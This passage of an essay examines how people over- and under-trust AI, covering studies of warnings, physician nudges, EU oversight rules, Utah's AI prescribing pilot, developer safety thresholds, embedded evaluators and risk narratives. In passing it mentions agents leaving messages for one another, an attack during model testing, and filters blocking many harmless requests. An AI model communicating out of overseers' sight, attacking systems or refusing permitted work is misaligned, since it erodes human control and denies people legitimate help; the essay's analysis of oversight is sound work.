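This is limited evidence that warnings cause underuse. The study had only 36 students, who spent about four minutes on the full text, and its design counted some sensible behaviour as underuse. Students who declined ChatGPT's answer had to choose from a list that no longer included it, so someone who wanted to solve the puzzle herself, and would have reached the same right answer, counted as ignoring good advice. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance.

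Longer or more practical training has had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that after a short workshop, middle-school students asked more follow-up questions when a request to the AI had been too vague, and were better at judging when the AI's answer was likely to be inadequate. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, trained 60 people to write better requests. Afterwards, the AI was less likely to repeat their mistakes, but those mistakes still affected its advice.

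Lessons about particular uses of AI may avoid creating general distrust. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) showed Australians without a university education either an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. A control group saw neither. The 592 people in the analysis then rated, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"), how likely they were to use ChatGPT in several situations.

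| Group | Lower-risk questions | Higher-risk questions | Trust in ChatGPT, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.89 | 3.12 | 3.17 |
| Images | 3.90 | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Animation | 3.94 | 2.42 | 2.58 |

Learning about a disease counted as lower risk, and interpreting a blood test counted as higher risk. The lessons reduced people's overall trust, but people remained just as willing to ask the lower-risk questions. People's trust became more specific, in Lee and See's terms.

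These are intentions, though, and people may act differently when they have a worrying test result. The study also assumes that avoiding higher-risk questions is wise. Its lessons are based on what ChatGPT could do up to May 2024. If a later model interprets blood tests well, the same animation will discourage people from getting useful help, so lessons like this need updating as often as the product.

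### Telling physicians how far to trust each answer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the June 2026 trial with 72 physicians, tests a more informative warning. The physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, and the nudge combined baseline accuracy figures with colour-coded confidence signals. A physician can use the accuracy figures to decide how far to trust the chatbot in general, and the confidence signals to decide which answers to check.

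Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 cases right and marks 20 of its answers in red, including eight of the ten errors. A physician who checks only the red answers can catch eight errors with 20 checks. She also has good reason to accept the other 80, of which 78 are right. If the red marks were no better than chance, they would include only two of the errors on average, and she would accept the other eight with misplaced confidence. A nudge of this kind can reduce both overestimation and underestimation of the AI, but only if the signals reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

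Because this nudge combines two cues, comparing it with no nudge can't show how much each contributes. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested similar cues separately and found that they had different effects. Seeing the AI's confidence made people more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, and so did being asked questions by the AI. But a display of the AI's past performance, which can give people reason to trust it in general but can't show which answers are wrong, seems to have made them rely on it more even when it was wrong.

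### Rules for human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls "automation bias". These requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

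Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The 44 physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a course on judging AI output critically, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The right to override a system is also little help if the person in charge has two minutes per case. The article is more useful as a reason for regulators to ask what overseers do, including how often they reject the system's output and how often those rejections are correct.

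Utah is trying a different approach, which reduces oversight as experience with the system grows. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot that began on October 5, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

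The number of patients in each stage limits what the physicians can learn from it. If the AI made serious errors with 3% of patients, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100. Seeing none is therefore good evidence that the serious error rate is below 3%, and seeing none in 500 would lower that limit to about 0.6%. But if the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such harm in the first 500. This schedule may be acceptable for acne creams, whose harms are mostly mild, but it would be much too short for a drug that could kill someone.

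These figures also assume that the reviewing physician notices every error. After approving 90 sensible prescriptions in a row, she may check the 91st less carefully and miss a mistake, and the estimated error rate would then be too low. Utah could test for this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to her queue. The stages base trust on evidence only if bad results at one stage delay the next. If they do, the pilot also guards against underestimation, because good results lead to wider use instead of more argument.

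### Thresholds, tests and resident evaluators

Measures against underestimation mostly apply to developers. Several have published safety frameworks, in which they set capability thresholds and state what they will do if a model reaches one. For example, a company may promise stronger safeguards once a model could help someone with little training make a known biological weapon. Deciding this in advance makes it harder for the company to explain away an inconvenient test result when a product is ready to sell.

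Anthropic has two thresholds of this kind for biology, a lower one for existing types of weapon and a higher one for new types. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A threshold also works only if evaluators get a model to show its full ability.

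A company that can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold may add safeguards as a precaution, as several did in 2025. This protects the public if the company has underestimated the model, but it also blocks some legitimate requests. Suppose people ask a model a million questions about biology, 100 of them with bad intentions. A filter that blocks 90% of the bad questions and 1% of the others will stop 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the model couldn't have helped with a weapon anyway, the filter has only made it less useful to students and doctors. The two aims do conflict here, but because of the filter rather than the test.

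Dangerous models also need safeguards before release, while the company is testing them and using them internally. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a rule that applies only at release would not have prevented it.

Since October 2026 some outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

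An evaluator who is present at the company every day could notice things that don't show up in a finished model's test scores, such as the messages that OpenAI's agents were leaving for one another in May. She could also see where the company trusts its own AI too much, for instance by letting it review code that nobody else reads. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, she is there with the company's permission, and she may hesitate to publish something that could end the arrangement.

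### Whether warnings about danger feed hype

Some critics argue that warnings about dangerous AI work as advertising, because people will assume that a program capable of destroying the world can also do ordinary work such as running a call centre. The warnings would increase overreliance only if they made people think AI is more capable and that belief made them trust its everyday answers more.

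Some evidence supports the first step. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people news headlines about AI and asked what they thought AI could do. In two experiments, headlines about existential danger raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The effect was weaker on a ten-point scale.

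No experiment seems to support the second step. Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure whether their participants would follow a chatbot's advice, and a person can easily think that AI is both powerful and untrustworthy, and might even use it less out of fear. Researchers could test this by having half of their participants read about AI breaking into a secured network, then giving everyone questions along with AI advice that is sometimes wrong. If those who read about the break-in followed more of the wrong advice than the others did, that would support the critics.

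The claim that such warnings attract investment has a similar problem. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests, more simply, that the release of ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which led to more concern about existential risk. Warnings and investment would then rise together even if the warnings did not attract investment.

### Whether attention to one risk crowds out the other

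In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* disputes. The editors worried that fear of a distant catastrophe uses up people's limited attention.

Hoes and Gilardi tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Each participant in the main groups read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. If attention to catastrophe crowds out other concerns, people who read about existential risks should have rated immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, as less serious than the control group did.

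Participants mostly didn't become less concerned about immediate harms. In the second experiment, their rating of how much these harms would matter fell by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, it rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. In every group of that experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

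This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget everyday harms, but it is weaker evidence about years of news coverage, and weaker still about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show how institutions set their agendas and spend their money. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

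An institution can neglect a risk even if its staff care about it as much as before. If a regulator has 20 technical staff checking medical software and moves five of them to testing models for hacking ability, only 15 remain to check the software. Hiring five new people to test the models would avoid that loss. There seem to be no experiments on such decisions. Researchers could check records of budgets, staff and inspections for signs that work on one risk took resources from another, but they would have to separate the effect of public alarm from other changes at the time.

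### Measurements that serve both aims

Many of these conflicts arise because warnings are vague. Hearing that "AI makes mistakes" can lead people to doubt every answer, and hearing that "AI is becoming dangerous" can lead them to expect every product to be highly capable. Published measurements of how well a specific system does a particular task can correct both overestimates and underestimates. Ibrahim and colleagues call for plain summaries of how models can be expected to perform, because most people can't tell what a score of 85% on a technical test means for them.

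For some tasks, such a summary would need two figures. An employee needs to know how reliably the system handles ordinary requests, while a security agency needs to know the most it can do when an expert can try many times.

The summary would also need a date and the exact model name, since figures for AI can become misleading within months. Some details should stay private, because a full account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers. The public could still learn how serious the ability is, while regulators and the owners of the affected software get the private details.

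Organisations can measure their own use in the same way. A hospital could record a doctor's first opinion, the AI's opinion, the final decision and the confirmed diagnosis. It could then work out how often its doctors follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice for each use of AI, such as reading X-rays or prescribing. It might find that its radiologists need to trust the software more and its junior doctors need to trust the chatbot less, in which case a single warning to all staff could not correct both errors.
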